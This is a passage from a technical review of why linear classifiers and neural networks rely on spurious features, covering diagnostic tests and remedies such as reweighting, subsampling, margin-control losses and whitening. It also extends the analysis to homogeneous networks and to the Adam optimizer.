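| Statistical skew | Unequal counts, duplicates included | No, but it fades only like 1/log t | Yes, at any fixed training time | No |
| Fitted noise | Few minority points, a large spurious scale and many noise dimensions | Yes | No | No, but the noise dimensions must keep pace with the data |
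| Unseen core directions | Core directions that the training inputs don't cover | Yes | No | Usually |

Two entries need qualification. Fitted noise disappears with more data because the number of noise dimensions it requires grows with the training set. At a minority share of 10%, 300 noise dimensions are enough for 1,000 points, but 2,000 points require about 512. For unseen core directions, Khani and Liang assume fewer training examples than features, but a direction can also go unseen in a larger training set if no inputs vary along it.

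### Tests that separate them

Five changes to the data or training procedure help identify why a classifier relies on the spurious feature. The entries below describe how each change should affect that reliance. For statistical skew, they describe a classifier after a fixed amount of training, and for the other mechanisms, they describe the solution that training approaches.

| Change | Noisy core | Geometric skew | Statistical skew | Fitted noise | Unseen directions |
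|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate majority points | Rises | Same | Rises | Same | Same |
| Solve the margin problem directly | Remains, if a solution exists | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Add distinct minority points | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls if they cover new directions |
| Shrink the spurious feature | Same | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Remove noise dimensions | Same | Same | Same | Disappears | May fall |

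Duplicating majority points adds no new constraints, so it can't change a max-margin or minimum-norm solution. Under statistical skew, replacing each majority point with ten copies raises the limit of B·w_sp by ½·ln 10, or about 1.15. If the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature's weight should also increase, because the copies make the spurious feature a better guide to the label.

These two mechanisms can produce almost identical weights. After training on the four-point dataset until t = 100 with p = 0.9 and B = 1, the core and spurious weights are 4.12 and 1.08. If the core feature instead has Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, the weights that minimize the exponential loss on unlimited data are 4 and 1.10. The difference becomes clear only with further training. By t = 1,000, the core weight on the four-point dataset has grown to 6.40, while with the noisy feature it stays at 4.

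A quadratic programming solver finds the max-margin classifier without following gradient descent's path, so slow convergence can't explain any weight left on the spurious feature. Running gradient descent for longer is a poor substitute because it converges so slowly that even 50,000 passes were not enough in the main simulation by Puli and colleagues.

Penalizing the squared norm is faster, but the penalty has to be very small. Puli and colleagues found that, with 800 dimensions, stronger penalties gave lower test accuracy than no penalty. They suggest that when the norm is limited, the classifier can lower its loss more by using the large spurious feature than the core feature. A strong penalty can therefore cause the reliance on the spurious feature that the test is supposed to detect.

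Every mechanism predicts that adding distinct minority points will help, so an improvement alone does little to distinguish them. Comparing distinct points with the same number of copies of existing minority points is more informative. If the copies help as much, the problem was the number of minority points, whereas if only distinct points help, it was geometry, fitted noise or coverage.

Adding distinct *majority* points can then distinguish these three mechanisms. Under geometric skew, it tends to increase reliance on the spurious feature, because a larger majority group contains harder pictures. Under fitted noise, it can reduce that reliance. With 100 minority points among 1,000, the classifier needs about 256 noise dimensions to do without the core feature, but with 100 among 10,000 it needs about 520, because there are many more majority points whose classification the noise weights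 must not disrupt. If the cause is unseen core directions, majority points help as much as minority points, provided they cover those directions.

Rescaling the spurious feature tests whether the classifier uses it for its information or because it is large. With a noisy core feature and plenty of data, the best rule compensates for a change of scale. If the spurious values are ten times smaller, their weight is ten times larger and the predictions stay the same. The other mechanisms depend on the norm or on the speed of learning, so shrinking the feature weakens all of them.

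Scale and imbalance are hard to tell apart in a short training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a model initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature when the spurious feature's strength times (2p - 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. The same product determines the first gradient step on the four-point dataset. A spurious scale of 2 with p = 0.75 and a scale of 1.25 with p = 0.9 both give a product of 1, and therefore the same first step. After much more training, B·w_sp approaches 0.55 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

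A more thorough version of the test is to whiten the data, which removes correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance. Holstege and colleagues derive what the max-margin classifier then does on data like that of Puli and colleagues, but with noise of variance σ² in both the core feature and the spurious feature (before scaling). In large samples with more noise dimensions than points, the core weight and the spurious contribution approach

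(1 + σ² - ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² - ρ²) and ρσ²/((1 + σ²)² - ρ²),

where ρ = 2p - 1. The spurious scale does not appear in either expression. These are also the weights that ordinary least squares would give the two features if it predicted the label from them alone. For p = 0.9 and σ² = 0.01 they are 0.97 and 0.02, and for σ² = 1 they are 0.40 and 0.24. On such data, whitening removes the reliance that comes from scale and keeps the part that noise in the core feature justifies.

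If a classifier relies on spurious features because it fits noise, removing noise dimensions should end that reliance once too few remain. This may also work when the reliance comes from core directions missing from the training data, if the training points span all the features that are left.

In the obesity experiment, we can rule out fitted noise without removing anything. The biased training set had 10 exceptions among 591 people. By the large-sample formula for normal noise, fitting them without a core feature would take about 46 noise dimensions, but the classifier had only 19 columns besides the spurious one. It was also a max-margin classifier, so slow convergence can't explain its errors. Geometric skew is therefore the most likely cause.

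In real images, it is often unclear which dimensions are noise, so researchers look for signs of memorization instead. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) defines memorization as accurate prediction on atypical training examples, such as those from minority groups, without the same accuracy on test examples. It locates this memorization in a small set of neurons and reports that suppressing it during training affected accuracy on minority groups.

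Which new pictures the classifier gets wrong is a better clue to the mechanism than a gap between training and test accuracy. The gap doesn't prove that the classifier fitted noise, because the two-feature example of geometric skew has the same gap without any noise dimensions. Under geometric skew with a single core feature, the classifier fails on the hard pictures. In the data of Puli and colleagues, every picture has the same core value, so errors on new minority pictures depend only on their noise.

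### Are the two skews exhaustive?

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the two skews are necessary as well as sufficient for failure, and that without them a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on an easy task does not rely on the spurious feature. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the skews "likely" capture all the possible failures of such models.

Their upper bound proves that the max-margin classifier must give the spurious feature zero weight if fitting the majority group, the minority group and the whole training set all takes the same norm. But a difference in these norms is not always enough to make the classifier use the spurious feature. For example, there could be two core features that, once multiplied by the label, are (1, 0) in every majority picture and (0, 1) in every minority picture. Fitting the minority group takes a norm of 1 and fitting everything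 takes 1.41, so r is about 0.71. The max-margin classifier still ignores the background, because any spurious weight would reduce the norm needed for one core feature but increase it by more for the other.

The core-only max-margin classifier is a sum of training points, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient. The optimality conditions of the margin problem imply that adding the spurious feature leaves this classifier unchanged exactly when we can choose coefficients with the same total in the majority and minority groups. In the example just given, each group has a total of 1. In the earlier two-feature example, only the hardest majority picture has a nonzero coefficient, so the classifier uses the background.

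When training stops early, the spurious weight stays at zero if the two groups are equal in size and contain the same core pictures in the same proportions. Equal sizes and equal norm costs are not enough. Suppose every majority picture has core value 1, while half of the minority pictures have core value 1 and the other half 3. Both groups have the same size and a norm cost of 1, but late in training the minority pictures with core value 3 contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the majority group has twice as many pictures that still contribute. With the exponential loss, B·w_sp approaches ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.35, as it would with two majority pictures for every minority picture. The claim of exhaustiveness is correct if "no skew" means that the groups match picture for picture, but not if it means only that their sizes and norm costs match.

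The account of Puli and colleagues adds noise dimensions and a large spurious scale as causes of failure, but it is still consistent with the theorem on geometric skew. The theorem counts the noise dimensions as core-side features, so fitted noise is one source of that skew.

The two results are compatible whether the noise dimensions count as core or spurious. Nagarajan and colleagues define core features as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error, and that classifier gives the noise dimensions no weight. On a strict reading, the noise would then be spurious, so the task would break condition 4 and the claim would not cover it. The proof of the bounds on the spurious weight doesn't depend on this distinction. It needs only one two-valued feature and a set of other features that can separate the training data, whether or not all of them are useful.

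Noise affects whether a failure occurs at all. An earlier analysis by Ahuja and colleagues concluded that ordinary training learns only the core feature when that feature is perfect. Puli and colleagues note that this conclusion followed from assuming no additional noise dimensions.

Unseen core directions and noisy core features also do not contradict the claim, because they arise in tasks that are not easy. In Khani and Liang's setting, the core features determine the spurious feature, which generally violates condition 3. A noisy core feature violates condition 1.

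## Changes to data, loss and geometry that counter each mechanism

Many remedies for spurious features act on only one mechanism, so whether a remedy works is also evidence about the cause. The simplest remedies change how much each training point counts.

### Reweighting and duplication

Reweighting multiplies each point's loss by a factor, usually one over the size of its group. Duplicating minority points has the same effect on the total loss. Both remove statistical skew but leave the max-margin classifier unchanged.

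Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether such weights also stop mattering in neural networks after long training. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data there was no clear relation between the two. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which are less noisy, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

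*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory for these observations that covers both linear classifiers and nonlinear networks. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) notes that weighting can still speed up convergence for linear models on imbalanced data.

Reweighting can offset some geometric skew early in training but not at the end, because a weight of k, like k copies, shifts a point's margin only by the fixed amount ln k. A weight of 100 on the minority group therefore raises its margin by about 4.6 relative to the majority's. This nearly doubles the minority margin when the majority margin is 5, but adds only 9% when the majority margin is 50.

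Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training for imbalanced classes rather than groups. They trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two large classes by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other at step 183. With the reweighted loss, it made balanced progress on all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength, which grows with the square root of class size. Weights of one over the square root of class size let the model separate the small classes from each other as fast as the large ones, but its final outputs are the same with or without the weights.

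A different loss can give importance weights a lasting effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall as a power of the margin, m^(-α), instead of exponentially. Multiplying such a loss by k is the same as dividing the margin by k^(1/α), and this division does not become negligible as the margins grow. With α = 2, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10.

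But these losses also make the statistical skew from unequal group sizes permanent, unless someone knows the groups and weights them correctly. On the four-point dataset with B = 1 and α = 1, the ratio of majority to minority margin approaches the cube root of p/(1-p). For p = 0.9 and no group weighting, the spurious weight approaches 35% of the core weight, whereas under the logistic loss it eventually becomes negligible.

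### Dropping majority points

Discarding majority points until the groups are equal in size removes the constraints those points impose, so it can reduce geometric skew. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the benchmarks where reweighting had failed for large models. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With balanced subsets, making models larger reduced worst-group error instead of raising it.

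Dropping points and weighting them have different effects in the square-root model, where the share of pictures with a core value below h is h². With 10,000 majority pictures, 100 minority pictures and a large spurious scale, the median of B·w_sp is 0.82. Copying each minority picture 100 times leaves it at 0.82. Keeping only 100 randomly chosen majority pictures makes the spurious weight equally likely to be positive or negative, so it no longer favors the original correlation, and the median of |B·w_sp| is 0.27. Some reliance on the background usually remains because the hardest pictures in two small groups are rarely equally hard.

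A common method of creating synthetic minority points, interpolating between real ones of the same class, adds no constraint to the max-margin problem. The margin of a weighted average of two points in the same class is the same weighted average of their margins, so if both margins are at least 1, the new point's margin is too. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that this kind of augmentation does not change the limit of gradient descent on separable data.

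Dropping majority points can lower accuracy on the majority group when the classifier fits noise. In the data of Puli and colleagues with 800 coordinates, a spurious scale of 10 and 100 minority points among 1,000, the max-margin classifier is right on about 99% of new majority points and 46% of new minority points. After dropping 800 majority points, the same large-sample formula gives a core weight of about 0.25 and no spurious weight, and accuracy is about 72% on both groups. The minority group gains 26 percentage points, but the majority group loses 27 because the classifier can fit nearly all of the remaining 200 points through noise. Puli and colleagues also warn of overfitting on the smaller dataset.

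If the classifier uses spurious features because the training data do not cover some core directions, dropping majority points can only make coverage worse. The remedy is to add new inputs, which can be unlabeled if robust self-training is an option.

### Requiring a larger margin from the minority group

Geometric skew exists because the minority group is easier to fit, so Nagarajan and colleagues suggest making that group artificially harder to fit. Their balanced max-margin classifier multiplies each minority margin by a small constant c, then maximizes the smallest resulting margin across both groups. This is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives majority points a margin of at least 1 and minority points at least δ = 1/c.

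In the two-feature example, the hardest majority picture has core value 0.1, all minority pictures have core value 1, and B = 1. The solution is

w_core = (1 + δ)/1.1 and w_sp = (1 - 0.1δ)/1.1.

| Required minority margin δ | Core weight | Spurious weight | New pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.82 | Minority, core value below 0.45 |
| 5 | 5.45 | 0.45 | Minority, core value below 0.08 |
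| 10 | 10.0 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 19.1 | -0.91 | Majority, core value below 0.05 |

The right value of c here is 0.1, which equals r, the norm needed to fit the minority group divided by the total. Nagarajan and colleagues say only that c should be sufficiently small, but too small a value reverses the classifier's reliance on the background.

The reversal is worse on data without geometric skew. On the four-point dataset with B = 1, requiring a minority margin of 10 gives a core weight of 5.5 and a spurious weight of -4.5, whereas the ordinary max-margin classifier gives the background zero weight. The balanced classifier then labels a cow as a camel if the grass is 30% greener than usual. The balanced margin is a remedy for geometric skew, and it creates a new problem when applied to data with only statistical skew.

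Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, found a loss that leads to the same classifier. For a point with margin m, their loss is

ω·log(1 + e^(ι - Δm)),

where the weight ω, the additive term ι and the factor Δ can each depend on the point's group. They prove that, as the limit on the weight norm increases, the minimizer of the total loss approaches a max-margin classifier with unequal margin requirements. Only Δ affects those requirements. If Δ is one tenth as large for the minority group as for the majority, the minority group must have ten times the margin. ω and ι shift the margins by fixed amounts, so they drop out in the limit.

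Early in training, the same factor has the opposite effect. At zero weights, the gradient from each point is proportional to ω·Δ, so a small Δ for the minority group reduces its influence just when the classifier is picking up the spurious correlation. Kini and colleagues therefore combine Δ with a larger ι for the minority group, which strengthens its early gradients without changing the limit. In their experiment with simulated classes, this combination reduced the time to reach a low error by orders of magnitude compared with Δ alone.

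On Waterbirds, a large network trained for 300 passes had a worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, of 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with only additive terms, 75.4% with only factors and 76.7% with both. Group distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss, reached 75.2% without the factors and 79.9% when combined with only the factors. The ranking fits the theorem, though the theorem is about linear classifiers.

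The factors in this experiment were group sizes relative to the largest group, raised to the power 0.3. They required a margin for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, about 3.4 times as large as for the largest group. But the right factor depends on how hard the groups are to fit, not directly on their sizes. In the square-root model, the power would be 0.5. In a model where the hardest core value quickly levels off, large groups would need no correction, however unequal their sizes.

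### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights, such as (λ/2)‖w‖², to the average loss. Nagarajan and colleagues propose it as a remedy for statistical skew because it speeds up convergence exponentially. The penalized loss has a single finite minimizer and curvature of at least λ in every direction, so gradient descent reduces the distance to the minimizer by a constant fraction per step.

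However, that minimizer approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier only as λ goes to zero. On the four-point dataset with B = 1 and the exponential loss, the minimizer's majority margin M solves M·e^M = 2p/λ, and its minority margin solves the same equation with 1-p in place of p. For p = 0.9, the spurious weight is 19% of the core weight at λ = 0.001 and 9% at λ = 0.000001.

Plain gradient descent reaches about the same ratios at t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. Adding weight decay to ordinary gradient steps saves little or no time here, because the rate of convergence to the minimizer is proportional to λ, up to a slowly growing factor. A solver that handles small penalties efficiently, such as Newton's method, does save time, but even then the ratio falls only like 1/log(1/λ).

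Weight decay has more effect when combined with reweighting. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on the squared norm restored some of the effect of their example weights, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. A norm penalty keeps the margins finite, so a fixed shift of ln k never becomes negligible. On the four-point dataset, giving the two groups equal total weight makes the weight on the spurious feature exactly zero at any λ. But the size of the penalty determines how strongly the example weights act, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose it for that purpose.

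### Equal margins

Puli and colleagues propose training that pushes all margins toward the same value, a remedy that needs no group labels. A classifier that relies on the background has larger margins on majority examples than on minority examples, so making the margins equal should discourage that reliance.

The paper proves that, for its own simulated data, if there are fewer coordinates than training points (d < n) and a classifier gives every training point exactly the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 its core weight is b and all its other weights are zero.

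The proof is linear algebra. Equal margins mean that the score on every training point equals b times its label, which gives n linear equations in d unknowns. The core-only weights satisfy all of them, and because the noise is random, the columns of the data are linearly independent, so no other weights do. (The sample must contain both groups. Otherwise the spurious coordinate is a multiple of the core coordinate.)

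The ordinary logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Puli and colleagues tried four margin-control losses, which fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise.

- The damped loss replaces m by m·(1 - σ(m/T)), where σ is the logistic function and T a constant. This product is largest at m ≈ 1.28T, where it equals 0.28T. (The paper mistakenly gives 0.278T as the margin itself.)
- The stitched loss follows the logistic loss up to a threshold u, then mirrors it, so a margin of u + 1 has the same loss as a margin of u - 1.
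- The log-penalty loss adds λ·log(1 + m²) to the logistic loss.
- Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced for other reasons, adds λ·m².

The damped loss gave nearly perfect test accuracy in the simulation with 300 coordinates and 1,000 points, where ordinary training had scored below 40%. Puli and colleagues then used image and text benchmarks to compare the losses with two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice gives more weight to points that a first model misclassifies. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second to represent members of a class alike across groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell comes from settings chosen with group labels on validation data, and the second from settings chosen without those labels.

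| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
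| Stitched | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

The advantage is clearest without group labels, where all four losses beat every alternative on every dataset. However, each figure averages only two runs, and the result for ordinary training on CelebA varied widely between them. That result also changed by more than 20 points across different combinations of step size and weight decay. The best combination used large values of both and stopped after 13 passes through the data, when the loss was about 0.4 in both groups. That loss corresponds to a typical margin of only about 0.7. Puli and colleagues conclude that large steps and strong weight decay can imitate margin control.

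The theorem does not explain these results, because all the networks had more parameters than training points. Many classifiers then have equal margins on every training point, and some rely on the background. In the simulated data with 2,000 coordinates, 1,000 points, B = 10 and a correlation of 90%, the smallest weights that give every point a margin of exactly 1 have a core weight of about 0.27 and a spurious contribution of 0.58. That classifier is right on about 24% of new minority points, which is better than the max-margin classifier's 10% but far from the core-only solution.

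### When the core value varies

Equal margins can also be the wrong goal when there is plenty of data. In the simulated data, every point has the same core value, so the core feature alone gives equal margins. But the core value varies between pictures of cows, so a classifier that uses only the core feature has unequal margins on them.

Suppose the core feature equals 0.1 times the label for half of all pictures and 1.9 times the label for the other half. The spurious feature is +1 or -1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, independently of the core value. This task meets all five conditions for an easy task. With enough pictures, each group includes some with core value ±0.1, so the max-margin classifier gives the core feature a weight of 10 and the spurious feature a weight of 0, and it makes no errors.

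Least squares is the most direct way to pull all margins toward 1. It minimizes the average of (margin - 1)², which leads to two equations:

1.81·w_core + 0.8·w_sp = 1

0.8·w_core + w_sp = 0.8.

The solution is w_core ≈ 0.31 and w_sp ≈ 0.55. A minority picture with core value 0.1 has a margin of 0.03 - 0.55 = -0.52, so the classifier misclassifies these pictures, which make up half of the minority group, even with unlimited data and a fully predictive core feature. When the classifier uses only the core feature, the margins differ by a factor of 19. Using the background as well makes the margins more equal for the 90% of pictures where the background agrees with the label.

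The effect of spectral decoupling depends on the size of its penalty, λ. At λ = 0.01, the core weight is about 1.17 and the spurious weight 1.33, so the classifier still misclassifies every hard minority picture. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the core-only classifier. Margin control therefore suits data where the core feature is about equally strong in every picture. When its strength varies more, a strong penalty on large margins can cause the reliance on the spurious feature that it is meant to remove.

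### Whitening

Whitening removes the max-margin classifier's preference for features with large values. In the formula of Holstege and colleagues, the ordinary squared norm depends on the weights v_k on the rescaled directions:

‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k,

where λ_k is the original variance along direction k. Fitting the max-margin classifier to whitened data minimizes Σ v_k² instead, without the divisors.

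For centered data, that sum is also proportional to the average squared margin on the training set. A max-margin classifier on whitened data therefore has the smallest average squared margin among all classifiers that give every point a margin of at least 1, so whitening favors equal margins. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centered data, spectral decoupling is the same as logistic regression on whitened data with a penalty on the squared norm.

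Unlike least squares, max-margin classification requires every margin to be at least 1. As a result, on the data with core values 0.1 and 1.9, it uses only the core feature after whitening, because any spurious weight would require a larger core weight for the hard pictures.

Whitening does not fix geometric skew. Suppose 1% of 1,000 majority pictures have core value 0.1, and the other majority pictures and all 10 minority pictures have core value 1. With B = 1, the core weight is 1.82 and the spurious weight is 0.82 both before and after whitening, because the majority pictures with core value 0.1 and the minority pictures still determine the solution. When the spurious feature is small, whitening increases the classifier's reliance on it. At B = 0.01, the ordinary classifier barely uses the background, with B·w_sp at 0.01, but whitening makes the scale irrelevant and raises B·w_sp to 0.82.

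The theoretical results of Holstege and colleagues concern fitted noise. When the data have fewer coordinates than points and the core feature equals the label, the whitened max-margin classifier uses only the core feature. If every margin is at least 1, the average squared margin is also at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all margins are equal, so the theorem of Puli and colleagues applies.

When there are more noise coordinates than training points, every whitened training point is a support vector. In the original coordinates, the classifier then has the smallest weights that give every point a margin of exactly 1. As the sample grows with the total noise variance held fixed, these weights approach the limits given earlier, about 0.97 (core) and 0.02 (spurious) for the paper's simulation settings.

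A sample of 1,000 points is still far from those limits. The proof contains a term that acts like a ridge penalty and vanishes only for large samples. With 2,000 coordinates, and with the simulation's spurious scale of 5 and total noise variance of 400, this penalty is about 0.2. The formula then gives a core weight of about 0.64 and a spurious contribution of about 0.28, and the resulting classifier is right on more than 90% of new minority points. But if each noise coordinate has variance 1, as in the data of Puli and colleagues, the total noise grows with the number of coordinates and the penalty never vanishes. Whitening then leads to the equal-margin classifier described above, which is right on 24% of new minority points.

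Whitening works worst when there are about as many noise coordinates as data points. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and rescaling them to variance 1 inflates noise that the classifier can use to fit individual points. Holstege and colleagues address this with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix, which adjusts the sample variances before rescaling. They also tried standardization, which gives each coordinate variance 1 but keeps the correlations between coordinates.

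Whitening the final-layer features of fine-tuned networks raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardization. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The researchers balanced the classes and chose the norm penalty by validation accuracy, without group labels. More recent networks gave similar results, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

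They also added whitening to three existing methods for retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, whitening improved worst-group accuracy for two of them, one that discards data to balance the groups and one that gives more weight to points an earlier model misclassified. Most other changes in worst-group accuracy were not significant. Whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points for the third method, which removes features associated with errors.

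Whitening assumes that high-variance features are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address the other causes Nagarajan and colleagues identified, and they cite work in which it harmed ordinary generalization by discarding useful information about variances. The large gain on Waterbirds suggests that the scale of the background features is part of the problem there. On MultiNLI, whitening shifted the classifier toward lower-variance directions but hardly changed worst-group accuracy, so scale is probably not the main reason that classifier relies on negation words.

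## From linear classifiers to neural networks and other optimizers

The theorems on geometric and statistical skew are about classifiers that are linear in fixed features, but most of the benchmark results come from deep networks. A weaker version of the max-margin theorem holds for many networks.

It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). L is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps on such networks, from the moment when the loss is low enough to guarantee a perfect fit to the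 training labels. They proved that the direction of the parameter vector θ can approach only stationary points of the problem

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where f is the network's output. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. A linear classifier has only one, the max-margin classifier, whereas a network can have many.

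The margin also grows slowly in neural networks. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, its margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, was still rising after 10,000 passes over the data. It had reached about 0.00018 with a constant step size and 0.0012 with steps that grew as the loss fell.

### Norm cost in a network

In a linear classifier, amplifying a feature with small input values a hundredfold takes a weight of 100, which adds 10,000 to the squared norm. A chain of two weights does the same with 10 and 10, which adds 200, and a chain of three adds about 65. Depth therefore shrinks the advantage of features with large input values. A feature's advantage depends on the parameter norm required to compute it, which also depends on how complicated the feature is. The even split between layers is typical. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) shows that, at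 stationary points of a common type of two-layer network, each neuron's incoming weights have the same norm as its outgoing weight.

The comparison behind geometric skew carries over if the network is wide enough to hold the two parts of the mixed classifier side by side, one computing the background and the other using the core features to give the minority group a margin of 2. Doubling the output of a homogeneous network multiplies its squared norm by 2^(2/L), so the smallest-norm network must use the background whenever

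2^(2/L)·C_min² + S² < C_all².

C_min is the smallest parameter norm that fits the minority group without the background, C_all is the smallest that fits all the data without the background, and S is the norm needed to compute the background part. With L = 1, the condition is the same as in the linear case. With two layers, the factor of 4 drops to 2, so when S is small, C_min only has to be below 71% of C_all instead of 50%.

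But gradient descent may end at a stationary point that isn't the smallest-norm network. Finding that network is also a non-convex problem, so no standard solver can compute C_min and C_all for a deep network as it can for a linear classifier.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

The linear results apply most directly when the earlier layers stay fixed and training changes only a final linear layer. Each picture is then represented by a fixed vector, the score is linear in the trained weights, and the margin problem is convex again. The results also require separable data, and a network that has fitted its training set has already made the final-layer features of that set separable. Holstege and colleagues applied whitening in this setting. The bounds on the spurious weight may not apply, however, because they assume that the spurious feature is orthogonal to the core features, and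 the directions a network learns for bird and background may not be orthogonal.

Much of a network's failure can come from that last layer. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8%. Refitting only the last layer on held-out data with balanced groups raised it to 71.0%, so the features evidently contained much information about the vehicle that the original last layer hardly used.

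### A network with neither skew

When all its layers are trained, a network can be fragile even without a skew. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in a ResNet trained on the colored-line control set. A max-margin linear classifier would ignore the lines in that set. If a linear classifier gives every image a margin of at least 1 but puts weight on the lines, setting those weights to zero and adjusting the intercept reduces its norm. Each image's margin becomes the average of the margins of its ten versions, which is still at least 1.

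The suspected network-specific cause could be that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A linear classifier can give the pixels under the lines zero weight, but a filter that detects the edge of a truck also responds to a line. Later layers then have to cancel that response, and training only requires them to do so for ten patterns at one brightness. This would resemble the earlier task with mixed features, where a classifier was sensitive to a feature unrelated to the label. The network's score would change with the lines even though the network was not using them as a shortcut.

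The margin theorem for networks assumes that the network is homogeneous. It doesn't cover ResNets, because their skip connections add together paths with different numbers of layers, which breaks homogeneity.

The order in which networks learn features is another possible explanation, though not for the control dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tracked a ResNet-50's output on Waterbirds pictures and on the bird and the background separately. For landbirds on land, the response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. The paper's theoretical condition for this, given earlier, cannot hold in the control dataset, because the lines there are uncorrelated with the class.

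### How the optimizer changes the norm

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring length by the largest absolute coordinate instead gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam behaves similarly because it divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which removes most of the difference in size between gradients.

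*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that Adam, applied to a linear classifier, tends toward the solution of

minimize the largest |w_j| subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

Minimizing the largest-coordinate norm favors signals spread over many coordinates. Suppose the training set contains only majority points. The core signal consists of 100 coordinates, each equal to 0.1 times the label, and the spurious signal is one coordinate equal to the label, so both signals have Euclidean length 1. Minimizing the Euclidean norm makes each weight proportional to the size of its coordinate, 0.05 for each core coordinate and 0.5 for the spurious one, so each signal supplies half the margin. Minimizing the largest-coordinate norm gives all 101 coordinates a weight of 1/11, so the core signal supplies 10/11 of the margin and the spurious signal 1/11.

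| Data | Spurious share, Euclidean norm | Spurious share, largest coordinate | Margin of a new minority point, largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core spread out, spurious concentrated | 50% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Core concentrated, spurious spread out | 50% | 91% | -0.82 |

The Euclidean solution gives a new minority point a margin of exactly zero in both cases. Adam's solution is much better in one case and much worse in the other.

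The comparison also depends on the size of the spurious coordinate. If it is b instead of 1, its share of the margin in the first dataset is b²/(1 + b²) for the Euclidean norm and b/(10 + b) for the largest-coordinate norm. These shares are equal at b = 0.1, the size of a single core coordinate. Adam's solution relies on the spurious coordinate more than the Euclidean solution does when b is smaller than 0.1, and less when b is larger.

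As in the Euclidean theory, adding one minority point to either dataset brings the spurious weight back to zero under the new norm. Geometric skew also still occurs, because the mixed classifier's largest weight is at most max(2·C_min, 1/B), with C_min now measured in the new norm. If this bound is below C_all, the solution must use the spurious feature. Unlike in the Euclidean case, however, rotating the input can change the result, because it can turn a concentrated signal into a spread-out one.

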